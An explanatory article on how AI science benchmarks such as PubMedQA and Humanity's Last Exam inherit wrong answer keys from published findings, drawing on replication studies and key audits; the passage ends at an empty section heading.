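# Scoring AI systems against answer keys that are often wrong

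## How a published finding becomes the correct answer in an AI test

Researchers measure what a language model knows about science by comparing its answers with an answer key, a list of answers they consider correct. Writing a key by hand is slow, and only specialists can do it for questions at the edge of a field, so many test builders take their answers from published studies. There are a huge number of these studies, and each already contains a conclusion written by people who know the subject.

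Published conclusions can serve as test answers as long as they are true. Many are false, at rates that differ by field, and people introduce more errors when they turn papers into questions. As a result, a model can lose marks for a correct answer.

### A question about statins

In *Do Preoperative Statins Reduce Atrial Fibrillation after Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting?*, Sakamoto, Watanabe and Satou (2011) reviewed the records of 203 people who had had bypass surgery at the researchers' hospital. Before the operation, 77 had been taking statins, which lower cholesterol, and 126 had not. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that often follows heart surgery, occurred in 16% of the statin group and 33% of the others. The researchers concluded that taking statins before surgery seems to reduce the complication.

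Eight years later, Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built *PubMedQA*, a large set of yes/no/maybe questions drawn from abstracts in PubMed, a search engine for biomedical articles. They looked for articles with a question as the title, used the title as the test question, and took the answer from the article's conclusion. Their printed example is the bypass paper, with "yes" as the keyed answer.

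In the original form of the test, the model gets the abstract without its conclusion, and "yes" is a fair reading of that abstract. But in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) removed the abstracts from 500 PubMedQA questions and kept the keyed answers, because people with medical questions don't usually have the relevant paper. Without the abstract, the statin question is about what statins do rather than about one hospital's records. Others have since scored systems on the same 500 bare questions, including *SEMA-RAG* (2026) and *MedCite* (2025), which calls the answer derived from the abstract's conclusion "ground truth". The *PubMedQA* entry in a UK government library of AI evaluations uses the statin question as its example.

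The evidence on this has changed. In a randomised trial reported in 2016, 1,922 heart-surgery patients received either a statin or a placebo. Atrial fibrillation followed in 21.1% of the statin group and 20.5% of the placebo group, and no subgroup showed a benefit. Since 2021, NICE's *Atrial fibrillation*, a British clinical guideline, has advised doctors not to start statins solely to prevent this complication. Its committee gave weight to the newer studies because they were larger and better than the old ones. *Preoperative statin therapy for adults undergoing cardiac surgery* (2024), a systematic review, pooled eight trials with 5,592 participants and concluded, with low certainty, that statins may make little to no difference.

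Li, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Perioperative statin administration with decreased risk of postoperative atrial fibrillation*, pooled 18 trials and did find a lower risk, but only in bypass patients, the group in the question. The 2024 reviewers were stricter and excluded trials without a registered protocol or ethics approval. On balance, "no" looks like the better answer today and "maybe" is defensible, but a grader using the PubMedQA key marks both as wrong.

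### Where the errors come in

Researchers run a study in a hospital and write a paper about it. A test builder turns the paper into a question and records in an answer key the answer that will count as correct. A grader then scores the model by comparing its answer with the key.

The study may produce a false finding. One cause is chance, which researchers guard against with the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment did nothing. Sakamoto and colleagues reported p = 0.005, so a drug with no effect would produce a difference that large in about one comparison in 200. Readers often mistake this number for the probability that the finding is false. A small p-value also does not rule out bias. The patients' own doctors, not the researchers, had decided who took statins, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affect the heart.

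A paper may also report a true finding but overstate its effect size. Effect size is the size of a measured difference or association, on a scale that allows comparison between studies. One such measure is the risk ratio, the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the other group, where 1 means no difference. The 2011 percentages give a risk ratio of about 0.48, meaning the treated group had about half the risk. The risk ratio in the 2024 review was 0.87, with a margin of error that includes 1.

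Small studies tend to exaggerate effects because they have low statistical power, meaning a low probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real. Suppose that statins really lowered the risk from 33% to 27%. A study with 77 patients in one group and 126 in the other would reach the customary threshold of p below 0.05 only about one time in seven. To reach it, the researchers would have to observe a drop of about 13 percentage points, twice the true one. If journals publish mainly the studies that reach the threshold, most of the estimates readers see will be inflated.

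The test question is also broader than the finding it is based on. The data published in 2011 came from one hospital between 2004 and 2007, and the paper used the words "seems to reduce". The question leaves out the hospital, the dates and the word "seems".

Some published numbers can't be reproduced from the data because of a coding error, a lost file or a choice the paper doesn't describe. One discrepancy here can be found from the abstract alone. Its percentages and totals fit only 12 cases among the 77 statin patients and 42 among the other 126, which makes 54 of 203 overall, or 26.6%, but the abstract gives 26%. The error is harmless, but a question asking for the overall rate would put it in the answer key.

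Writing the question also introduces mistakes. Jin and colleagues had two annotators with medical training label each of 1,000 questions. Only one annotator saw the abstract's conclusion. The two discussed any disagreements and dropped the question if they could not agree. Jin and colleagues estimated from the annotators' individual error rates that as few as 1% of the labels could be wrong. This estimate covers cases in which both annotators misunderstood the abstract, not cases in which the abstract itself was wrong, so the statin label counts as correct. For another 211,300 items, meant for training models rather than testing them, Jin and colleagues used an automatic rule that turned a title making a statement into a question and set the answer to "yes" unless the verb was negated. This rule misses any qualification that appears only in the body of the paper.

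Test builders must also decide how to grade numerical and free-text answers. *SciPredict*, a Scale Labs test on the outcomes of recent experiments, grades numerical answers against a range of values that its builders consider reasonable. It grades free-text answers against one to ten criteria written by experts, which another language model applies. A poorly chosen range can reject good answers or accept bad ones. The grading model can also misjudge whether an answer meets the criteria, which makes the score wrong even when the key is right.

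Finally, a correct answer can go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test released in 2023 in which the keyed answer for the world's most populous country is China. The correct answer is now India. In the statin case, the evidence against "yes" was already available when the builders made the key, because the large trial appeared three years before PubMedQA, but their procedure did not require anyone to look for it.

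### Agreement, accuracy and other measures

Three quantities keep these things apart. For each question there is the model's answer, the keyed answer and the true answer.

- The agreement score, A, is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the keyed answer.
- True accuracy is the share on which the model's answer matches the true answer.
- The key error rate, e, is the share on which the keyed answer differs from the true answer.

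Test builders can compute A directly, and they usually call it "accuracy", as Xiong and colleagues do. They can only estimate true accuracy, because computing it would require knowing the true answers. The two can differ only on questions with a wrong key, so the gap is never larger than e. If the true answer to the statin question is "no", a model that answers "no" gains in true accuracy but loses in agreement. For questions whose answers change over time, Jiang and colleagues define the Evaluation Misleading Rate as the share where the model gives the current answer and the key contradicts it.

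Many tests ask for probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers and usually score them with the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, which are coded 0 or 1. Lower is better. A model that puts 80% on "yes" for the statin question scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the answer key is "yes" and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is "no", so a wrong key can make a good answer score badly. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the rates at which the events occur. When a well-calibrated model gives claims an 80% probability, about 80% of them turn out true. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures only ranking. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so coin-flipping gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A model that gives every true claim 99% and every false one 90% has a perfect AUC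 but poor calibration.

### Three ways to check a finding

The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that works on research transparency and is building tests for AI systems, distinguishes three ways of re-examining a study, all of which people loosely call "replication". The statin literature has an example of each.

A replication tests an earlier claim with new data. The 2016 trial counts as one, although its design was far stronger than the 2011 study's and its patients were having several kinds of heart surgery. When a replication gets a different result, the original claim may be false, or the effect may depend on something that differed between the two studies.

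A reproduction repeats the original analysis on the original data. Someone with the 2011 hospital records could rerun the authors' statistical model and check whether the figures match. A match would show that the authors calculated and reported their results correctly, but not whether statins work, because rerunning the biased comparison would give the same biased answer.

A robustness check applies a different defensible analysis to the original data. *Relationship between preoperative statins use and atrial fibrillation (AF) after cardiac surgery* contains several analyses of one set of 7,276 patients. In the unadjusted comparison, atrial fibrillation was less common among statin users (19.8% against 22.5%). After statistical adjustment for factors such as earlier atrial fibrillation and urgent surgery, the difference nearly disappeared. When the researchers instead matched 1,528 statin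 users with 1,528 similar non-users, the difference reappeared (20.4% against 24.9%). A test builder who took the answer from this dataset could have marked either "yes" or "no" as correct, depending on which analysis the question used.

### What the paper will say and what is true

Some tests that use published findings as answer keys measure recall of facts already in the literature. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, call these tests backward-looking and count PubMedQA among them. In other tests, a model predicts a study's outcome from its methods. In the one that Luo and colleagues built, the model chooses between a real abstract and a copy with an altered result. In a third kind, an AI agent re-runs an analysis or carries out a replication, as in *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026).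 There the agent must commit to a plan, follow it, and then judge whether the original claim held up. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* notes that some of the studies failed to replicate. Forecasting tests cover results that do not exist yet when the model answers.

A test built from published findings can measure whether an AI system predicts what a paper will say or whether it predicts what is true. When the literature is right, both targets give the same answer, and the test builder need not choose. When a finding is false, the answers differ, and the key's error rate depends on which target the builder had in mind. If the target is what the paper says, a key that repeats a false finding is still correct, and only slips such as a misread abstract count as errors. The 1% that Jin and colleagues estimated is an error rate of this kind. If the target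 is the truth, every false finding in the source papers also counts as an error, and 1% is at best a lower bound.

Predicting what papers will report is a worthwhile skill. Luo and colleagues want models that help scientists foresee results and design studies, and they list the unreliability of individual studies among the reasons prediction is hard. But someone who is good at predicting results may know that a particular result will not hold up. For example, a cardiologist could doubt that statins prevent atrial fibrillation and still expect a retrospective study of 203 patients from one hospital to find a benefit.

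A score does not show which of these abilities produced it. The systems that Xiong and colleagues tested could search 23.9 million abstracts from PubMed, which is also the source of the PubMedQA questions. A system that finds the 2011 abstract and copies its conclusion is marked correct on the statin question, while one that also finds the 2016 trial and gives it more weight is marked wrong.

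## How often published findings fail to hold up

When a test builder copies answers from published conclusions and wants those answers to be true, the answer key's error rate depends largely on what share of the conclusions are false. Some researchers have calculated this share from how scientists run studies and choose which to publish. Others have retested a selection of published findings with new data.

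### Where false findings come from

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out what share of a field's positive findings are true. A positive finding is a claim that some effect or association exists, backed by a p-value below a threshold. The share of true ones, which he called the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on three quantities:

- R, the prior odds: the number of true hypotheses divided by the number of false ones, among those that researchers test.
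- Power: the probability that a study of a true hypothesis comes out positive.
- Alpha: the probability that a study of a false hypothesis comes out positive, by custom 0.05.

PPV = (power × R) / (power × R + alpha)

Suppose R, the prior odds that a hypothesis is true, is 0.25, power is 0.5 and alpha is 0.05. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, 200 are true and 800 are false. Studies detect half of the true ones, giving 100 positive results, and 5% of the false ones test positive by chance, giving 40 more. So 100 of the 140 positive results are true, or 71%. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives a shortcut, which is to multiply the prior odds by power divided by alpha. Here that is 0.25 × (0.5 / 0.05) = 2.5, or odds of 5 to 2, which is again 71%.

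Low power reduces the number of true positives but not the number of false positives. At 20% power, the same 1,000 hypotheses produce 40 of each. Power this low is common. Stanley, Carter and Doucouliagos examined 200 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) covering nearly 8,000 psychology papers. They found median power of just above 36%, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices*. In political science, Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2022) collected over 16,000 tests for *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered* and found median power of about 10%. If R were 0.25 in both fields, the PPV would be 64% in psychology and 33% in political science.

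Journals also prefer positive results, and authors know this. In the worked case, only 140 of 1,000 tests came out positive, but the share in print is much higher. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, plotted more than a million results from medical papers by how many standard errors each lay from zero, and found a conspicuous gap between −2 and 2, where results miss the 0.05 threshold. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, examined 200 papers and estimated that 2,747 of 3,066 claims, or 89.6%, were statistically significant. With 36% power, only about 36% would be significant even if every hypothesis were true.

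Hiding negative results keeps readers from seeing that a positive result was one attempt among several, though it does not by itself change the PPV of a single study. If five teams test each of the 1,000 hypotheses and readers hear only about positive results, 194 true hypotheses and 181 false ones will have at least one positive study behind them. The share that are true falls from 71% to 52%.

One team can produce the same effect by measuring five independent outcomes and reporting whichever gives a positive result. Researchers can also change which patients they exclude, which subgroup they look at or how they define the disease. Ioannidis represents all such bias with one number, u, the share of otherwise negative analyses that researchers report as positive. With u at 0.1, the worked case gains 10 true positives and 76 false ones, and the PPV drops to 49%.

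His estimates vary a lot between kinds of research. A positive finding from a large, well-run randomised trial is true about 85% of the time if the treatment had an even chance of working. A positive finding from a small early-phase trial is true about one time in four. In a search through 100,000 gene variants of which ten matter, a variant that barely passes the 0.05 threshold has a 0.12% chance of being one of the ten. Early genetic findings did often fail to replicate. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, cite a survey of 166 reported links between genes and common diseases that researchers had studied at least three times, of which six replicated consistently.

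Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suppose but found Ioannidis's argument partly circular. They argued that his model weakens the evidence from any study so much that a high positive predictive value (PPV) is almost impossible. Ioannidis (2007), in a reply with the same title, denied having assumed that all significant p-values are close to 0.05 and noted that the formula can be used with any threshold.

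A stricter threshold makes a positive finding more likely to be true. A study with 50% power at 0.05 has about 20% power at 0.005, and in the worked case 91% of findings that pass the stricter threshold are true. But that figure assumes no bias. If u stays at 0.1, the PPV cannot rise above R/(R + u), which is 71%, however strict the threshold and however large the study. Most of the disagreement is therefore about bias and prior odds, and nobody can observe either one directly. The model explains well why false findings accumulate, but a test builder cannot reliably estimate from it how many there are.

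### Why published effects are too large

The PPV formula also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, a feature that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* traces to the statistics of diagnostic tests. But effects vary in size, and a paper can be right that an effect exists and badly wrong about how big it is. Small studies are especially prone to this error. In the statin example, a study could reach the threshold only by observing about twice the true drop in risk.

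In *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026) measured how much significant estimates exaggerate the true effect at different levels of power. They simulated trials that compare the average result in two groups until they had about 500,000 significant results at each level. The significant estimates averaged 2.12 times the true effect at 20% power, 1.41 times at 50%, and 1.13 times at 80%, the level many clinical trials aim for. When power was below 30%, fewer than 5% of the significant estimates in the right direction were within 25% of the true value.

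van Zwet and Cator proved the general result for any unbiased estimate with normally distributed error. The exaggeration depends only on the true effect divided by its standard error, and it shrinks steadily as power rises. They also proved that when power is 50% or less, the usual 95% confidence interval around a significant result contains the true value less than 95% of the time. A grader who accepts any number inside the published interval can therefore still reject the right one.

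Answers taken from meta-analyses can also be wrong. Pooling studies reduces random error, but the pooled estimate is biased if the published studies are a biased selection. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022, *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses*) reanalysed more than 68,000 meta-analyses with methods that correct for selective publication. They compared the average effect before and after correction, and calculated the probability that each effect exists, starting from even odds.

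| Field | Meta-analyses | Uncorrected effect ÷ corrected effect | Median probability of an effect, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 67,386 | 1.62 | 38.0% → 29.7% |
| Environmental sciences | 199 | 1.78 | 99.8% → 70.7% |
| Psychology | 605 | 1.39 | 98.9% → 55.7% |
| Economics | 327 | 2.16 | 99.9% → 29.7% |

These corrections rely on indirect evidence, such as small studies reporting larger effects, a pattern that can also arise when studies really do differ. Medicine may look better partly because its meta-analyses include outcomes such as side effects, where researchers have little reason to want a significant result.

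### Testing 274 claims again

A more direct approach is to collect new data. Tyner and colleagues report the replications from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They started from a random sample of 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals of business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. They marked 1,500 papers as eligible and looked for teams with the skills and money to repeat the studies. Teams began work on 198 papers and finished 164, covering 274 claims.

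Independent reviewers checked each team's plan, as did at least one of the original researchers if any agreed. The team then registered the plan publicly before starting. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original researchers had not used. The samples were usually larger than the original ones (a median of 545 against 206, among studies whose effect sizes could be compared). The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one.

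Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. Some papers contributed many claims, so Tyner and colleagues also counted each paper once and gave it partial credit if only some of its claims held up. On that count, 80.8 of 164 papers (49.3%) replicated, with a 95% confidence interval of 43.8% to 54.7%. Another 40.4% showed no significant effect, and 9.7% showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern.

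Effects were also smaller in the replications. The researchers converted results to Pearson's r, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where they could. The median fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring r gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so a typical finding explained about 6% of the variation in the original papers and about 1% in the replications. The replication effect was smaller than the original in 80.3% of papers.

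Economics had the lowest replication rate, at 42.5%, and education the highest, at 63.1%. These rates are a poor basis for ranking the fields, because the education figure comes from 13 papers and the differences between fields were no larger than chance would produce.

The overall rate was in line with earlier projects, most of which had stayed within one discipline. The Open Science Collaboration repeated psychology studies in 2015, Camerer and colleagues repeated economics laboratory experiments in 2016, and Errington and colleagues repeated preclinical cancer experiments in 2021. Tyner and colleagues summarise several projects in the social and behavioural sciences that together made hundreds of replication attempts. They say that about half of the well-powered replications succeeded and that effects were about half their original size. They describe the cancer biology results as similar.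 SCORE's contribution was to draw its candidates at random from many disciplines.

### Thirteen definitions of success

A replication usually counts as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. This test is crude, because a replication with p = 0.049 passes and one with p = 0.051 fails, even if the two measured almost the same effect. Tyner and colleagues therefore applied 13 criteria, each to the papers whose statistics allowed it. Several of the criteria use a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another.

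| Criterion | A replication succeeds if | Papers that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | the two studies, pooled, show a significant effect in the original direction | 75% |
| Small telescopes | its effect is not clearly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | 69% |
| Bayesian meta-analysis | the pooled data give at least moderate evidence of an effect | 59% |
| Prediction interval | its effect lies in the range expected from the sampling error of both studies | 51% |
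| Subjective interpretation | the replication team or project coordinators judge it a success | 51% |
| Replication Bayes factor | its data fit the original result better than they fit no effect | 50% |
| Significance and pattern | it is significant with the original pattern | 49% |
| Sceptical p-value | its data would overcome doubts just strong enough to cancel the original result | 49% |
| Correspondence test | the two effects differ by less than a fixed margin | 45% |
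| Sum of p-values | the two p-values add up to less than a fixed limit | 42% |
| Original interval | its effect lies in the original study's confidence interval | 39% |
| Bayes factor | its data alone give strong evidence of an effect | 35% |
| Replication interval | the original effect lies in the replication's confidence interval | 29% |

The rates run from 28.6% to 74.8%, largely because the criteria measure different things. Pooling each original study with its replication gives the highest rate because every original result was already positive and counts towards the pooled result. The interval criteria test whether the published effect size was right, so a replication that confirms the effect at a third of that size can fail them. The significance criterion is closer to what the builder needs for a test question of the form "does X affect Y?", while the interval criteria are closer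 for a question that asks for a number. The literature does clearly worse on two of the three interval criteria. The third, the prediction interval, is more lenient because it allows for sampling error in both studies.

van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, checked how well such criteria work at the sample sizes found in SCORE. They concluded that one original study and one replication often hold too little information to settle whether a finding replicated, especially when the true effect is zero or small. They advise estimating the effect from both studies together, with a correction for the original having been selected because it was significant. The method that performed best in their tests rejected "no effect" in 72.9% of 225 pairs of studies. Across the methods they used to combine studies, the figure mostly fell between 59.2% and 81.3%.

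### Going back to the original data

SCORE also checked published results without collecting new data. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 papers for reproduction, in which analysts repeat the original analysis on the original data. The original authors had made their data available for only 144 of these papers. The team could rebuild the datasets for 38 more from sources such as public records, and analysts tested 143 papers in all.

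They reproduced 53.6% of these precisely, meaning that every statistic they checked for a claim matched. The figure rises to 73.5% with approximate matches, in which effects came within 15% of the published value and p-values within 0.05. Some of the failures reflect poor documentation more than wrong numbers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), analysts at least approximately reproduced 91% of papers when they had both the data and the code, but 38% when they had to reconstruct the dataset themselves. No one knows how the many papers whose data couldn't be obtained would have done. Miske and colleagues obtained data for about half of the political science papers in their sample and about 3% of the education papers.

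*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel et al., 2026) tested one claim from each of 100 studies. At least five analysts per study received the original data and the question, and each chose a defensible method. Effects were compared in Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the published effect, and 57% came within 0.20. The conclusions matched more often, with 74% of the reanalyses agreeing with the original paper, 24% finding no effect or being inconclusive, and 2% finding the opposite effect.

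These rates can't be multiplied together to get the share of papers that would pass every check. The checks covered different samples of papers, and multiplying the rates would also require the checks to be independent. According to a summary by the Center for Open Science, Abatayo and colleagues found that the various measures of credibility are only weakly related to each other. A test builder who confirms that a paper's numbers can be reproduced has learned little about whether the finding would replicate.

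### What a failed replication proves

A replication rate of 49.3% does not mean that 50.7% of the findings are false. A replication can miss a real effect, and a false finding can get lucky twice. Let p be the share of original findings that are true and w the replication's power, the probability that it succeeds when the finding is true. A false finding "replicates" only if chance produces a significant result in the right direction, which happens 2.5% of the time. Then

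0.493 = p × w + (1 − p) × 0.025

and p = 0.468 / (w − 0.025). If w is 0.9, about 53% of the findings are true. If w is 0.7, about 69% are.

A w between 0.7 and 0.9 is reasonable, even though the published power figure is 99.6%. That figure is the chance of detecting the *original* effect, which is probably inflated. A study with 99.6% power against an effect has about 64% power against one half as large. The median effect in SCORE fell by more than half, but false findings account for part of that fall, so the effects in true findings probably shrank less.

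With the same numbers, a finding that fails to replicate still has about an 11% chance of being true if w is 0.9, and a 41% chance if w is 0.7. A successful replication is much more informative, because under these assumptions only about 2% of the findings that replicate are false.

In SCORE, 9.7% of papers had significant reversals, which does not fit this calculation. If every replication measured exactly the same effect as the original, chance would produce reversals in only about 1% of papers. Something else must have differed, such as the people studied or hidden biases in the data, and it could also make false findings appear to replicate. If all the reversals came from false findings, and false findings produced significant results in the original direction just as often, p would fall to 44% at w = 0.9 and 57% at w = 0.7.

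van Aert and colleagues arrive at a more favourable estimate by another route. For 211 pairs of studies they calculated how likely the true effect was to be zero, small, medium or large. On average, zero got a probability of 27.5%, so roughly 72% of the claims would have some effect behind them. Their method assumes that both studies measured the same effect, which the reversals put in doubt. Small effects, with r around 0.1, got the highest average probability, 32.1%. In such cases the key to a yes/no question could be right while the published number is far too large.

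### Objections to the replication evidence

Authors whose work fails to replicate often answer, sometimes rightly, that the new study tested something else. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on what the original claim was about. If an effect existed in 2009 but has since vanished, the original paper was still correct.

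This is a better defense of the paper than of an answer key. The statin question doesn't specify a year or hospital, so if the answer depends on either, an unqualified "yes" is wrong for some of the cases the question covers.

Another complaint is that replicators may do poor work because they lack skill or expect to fail. SCORE's advance review, use of original materials and large samples make this less likely as a general explanation for failed replications. Replications that used existing data, and so required no new experiment, succeeded about as often as those that collected new data (51.4% against 47.8% of papers). Tyner and colleagues still warn against treating any single outcome as final, since a team can make mistakes that reviewers miss.

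A stronger objection is that SCORE replicated only positive results, and any group picked for high scores tends to score lower the second time. Tyner and colleagues accept that some of the decline is expected for this reason. In their 200-paper subsample, about 90% of the claims were significant, so taking only positive results would have excluded about one claim in ten. Journals also select for positive results, which is one reason the literature is unreliable. These claims are the right population for estimating errors in answer keys, because someone who builds a test from abstracts draws on the same mostly positive claims.

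Cost also affected which papers were replicated. Only 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers had a completed replication, and psychology's share rose from about 25% of the eligible papers to about 35% of those replicated. SCORE's results don't show whether expensive studies are more or less reliable than cheaper ones.

A false finding can also replicate, because the original study and its replication can share the same flaw. For example, a second set of hospital records could repeat the bias in the 2011 statin comparison and show the same misleading benefit. The formula for p would then count the finding as true.

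### Where the rate does not apply

SCORE's 49.3% applies only to quantitative claims that an effect exists, in research on people and their institutions, mostly from well-known journals. The sample includes no physics, chemistry or laboratory biology, and it covers medicine only through journals such as *Health Psychology* and *Psychological Medicine*. The figure therefore can't serve as an error rate for a chemistry test or for a set of clinical questions like PubMedQA.

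Under the PPV formula, a field that measures big effects precisely and tests hypotheses with good prior odds should produce far fewer false findings than one that searches thousands of weak associations. The earlier replication project provides direct evidence about preclinical cancer research. For medicine more broadly, the estimates by Bartoš and colleagues suggest that effects are inflated, but these estimates come from statistical corrections rather than repeated studies and can't be converted into a share of wrong yes/no answers.

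The papers in SCORE are also getting old. Many journals have since begun to require authors to share data and code, and the Center for Open Science thinks newer work may hold up better. Tyner and colleagues found no significant change in replication rates from year to year within the ten years SCORE covered.

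## Wrong keys in science benchmarks, and why selecting hard questions collects them

Replication projects do not cover the questions in AI science tests, but several groups have checked the answer keys directly. Most of this work concerns Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions released in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, and biology, medicine and chemistry together make up just under a fifth. The experts who wrote the questions also supplied the answers, whereas PubMedQA takes its answers from abstracts. HLE's builders kept only questions that AI models got wrong, which tends to accumulate wrong keys even when the question writers make few mistakes.

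### How Humanity's Last Exam got its questions

Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, contributed questions. Each question needed a short answer or a set of options, plus a written solution. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports that question writers had to try each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, before submitting it. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. More than 70,000 logged attempts yielded about 13,000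 questions for human review. Reviewers with graduate degrees suggested improvements and, with the organisers, narrowed the pool to 6,000 and then to the final set, keeping some questions private.

For most questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), only the question's writer had to work through the solution. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. The *Nature* version of the paper drops the time limit but still says that reviewers were not expected to check every solution in full.

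The organisers checked a sample by recruiting students from top American universities to solve 200 questions completely. They removed or revised questions with similar faults, then repeated the exercise on another 200. Auditors, organisers and the original authors discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The final estimate was an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4%, with a margin of about five points either way because the sample was only 200 questions. After the release, the organisers also invited the public to report errors.

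### Two audits of the biology and chemistry questions

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, tried its agents on HLE's biology and chemistry questions in 2025 and noticed mistakes in the key. It then had human experts and its own software compare the answers with published research, and reported that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the answers to 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only questions in these subjects. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

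FutureHouse blamed the incentives for question writers, who earned money and credit for questions that models could not answer. One way to write such a question is to make it a trick. For example, one HLE question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The keyed answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which laboratories have made only five atoms, so a model that answers radon, the rarest natural noble gas, is marked wrong. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid, that it may be too reactive to count as noble, and that published inventories of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

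The HLE organisers responded by reviewing a biology, chemistry and health subset themselves and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. Much of the gap comes from how the two groups counted. The organisers used several reviewers per question and let authors reply to criticism. If they had counted every question that even one expert objected to, their rate would have been 25%, close to the bottom of FutureHouse's range. The organisers report cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that supported an answer and the others did not.

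They gave two more reasons why outsiders might overcount errors. Some questions draw on the question writer's laboratory experience, which a literature search can't confirm. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for a source that proved the answer.

These are reasonable points, but the organisers' procedure could err in the other direction by accepting wrong keys. Authors have a stake in defending their questions, and a reviewer may defer to someone who knows more about a narrow subject. The two audits put the share of doubtful keys in these subjects between 18% and 29%, and some of those keys are probably right.

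### Sorting all 2,500 questions

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the entire test. They judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately, because a clear question can still have a wrong answer, or a right answer with a bad solution. They work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models.

In the first stage, outside specialists assessed each part, and several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and passed only the 668 questions whose wording and answer both looked sound. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to the others without changing what each question was meant to test, and the in-house experts chose or combined the proposals to produce 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 stayed undecided because settling them would have required expertise the team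 lacked, unstated assumptions or outside references, or because experts disagreed about them.

This does not mean that 73% of HLE's keys are wrong, because some repairs changed only the written solution, which plays no part in grading. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many questions had their wording or answer changed. Zhai and colleagues scored models before and after the repairs, both on the full text-only set and on just these changed questions. For five of the seven models in their main comparison, the gain on the full set was 26% of the gain on the changed questions, so the changed questions must make up about 26% of the set. Some of them needed only clearer notation, but some of the 689 undecided questions presumably also have wrong answers.

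Zhai and colleagues sorted the faults into 19 types: five for questions, ten for solutions and four for answers. The four answer faults are wrong answers, incomplete answers, answers too vague to check, and answers distorted by an error in units or notation. Wrong answers were the most common of these in all five subjects they analysed, making up from about 70% of answer faults in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. Question faults varied more between subjects. In computer science, 95% were formatting or notation errors that obscured the meaning, while in physics the most common fault was ambiguity.

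The size of the undecided group reflects the checkers' expertise as much as the test itself. The second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts could settle an answer objectively. Among the engineering and humanities questions that failed the first stage, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers were labelled "uncertain" and few "wrong".

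One of the repaired questions shows how hard it can be to say where the fault lies. It concerns speculative decoding, a way of making a language model write faster. A small draft model proposes the next token (a word or part of a word), and a larger target model accepts it with probability

min(1, P_target / P_draft)

where the two P's are the probabilities that each model gives to that token. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when one model plays both roles. The original key was "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics chips use different routines for the two roles, so rounding makes the probabilities differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, because the ratio of two equal probabilities is 1.

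The new answer is right about the algorithm. But an engineer who ran this check on real hardware could see a rate slightly below 1, and HLE's organisers had invited questions based on hands-on experience. The fault may therefore lie more with the question, which did not separate theory from practice, than with the key. Changing the key moved the penalty from models that give the textbook answer to models that give the practical one.

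### When the literature is the judge

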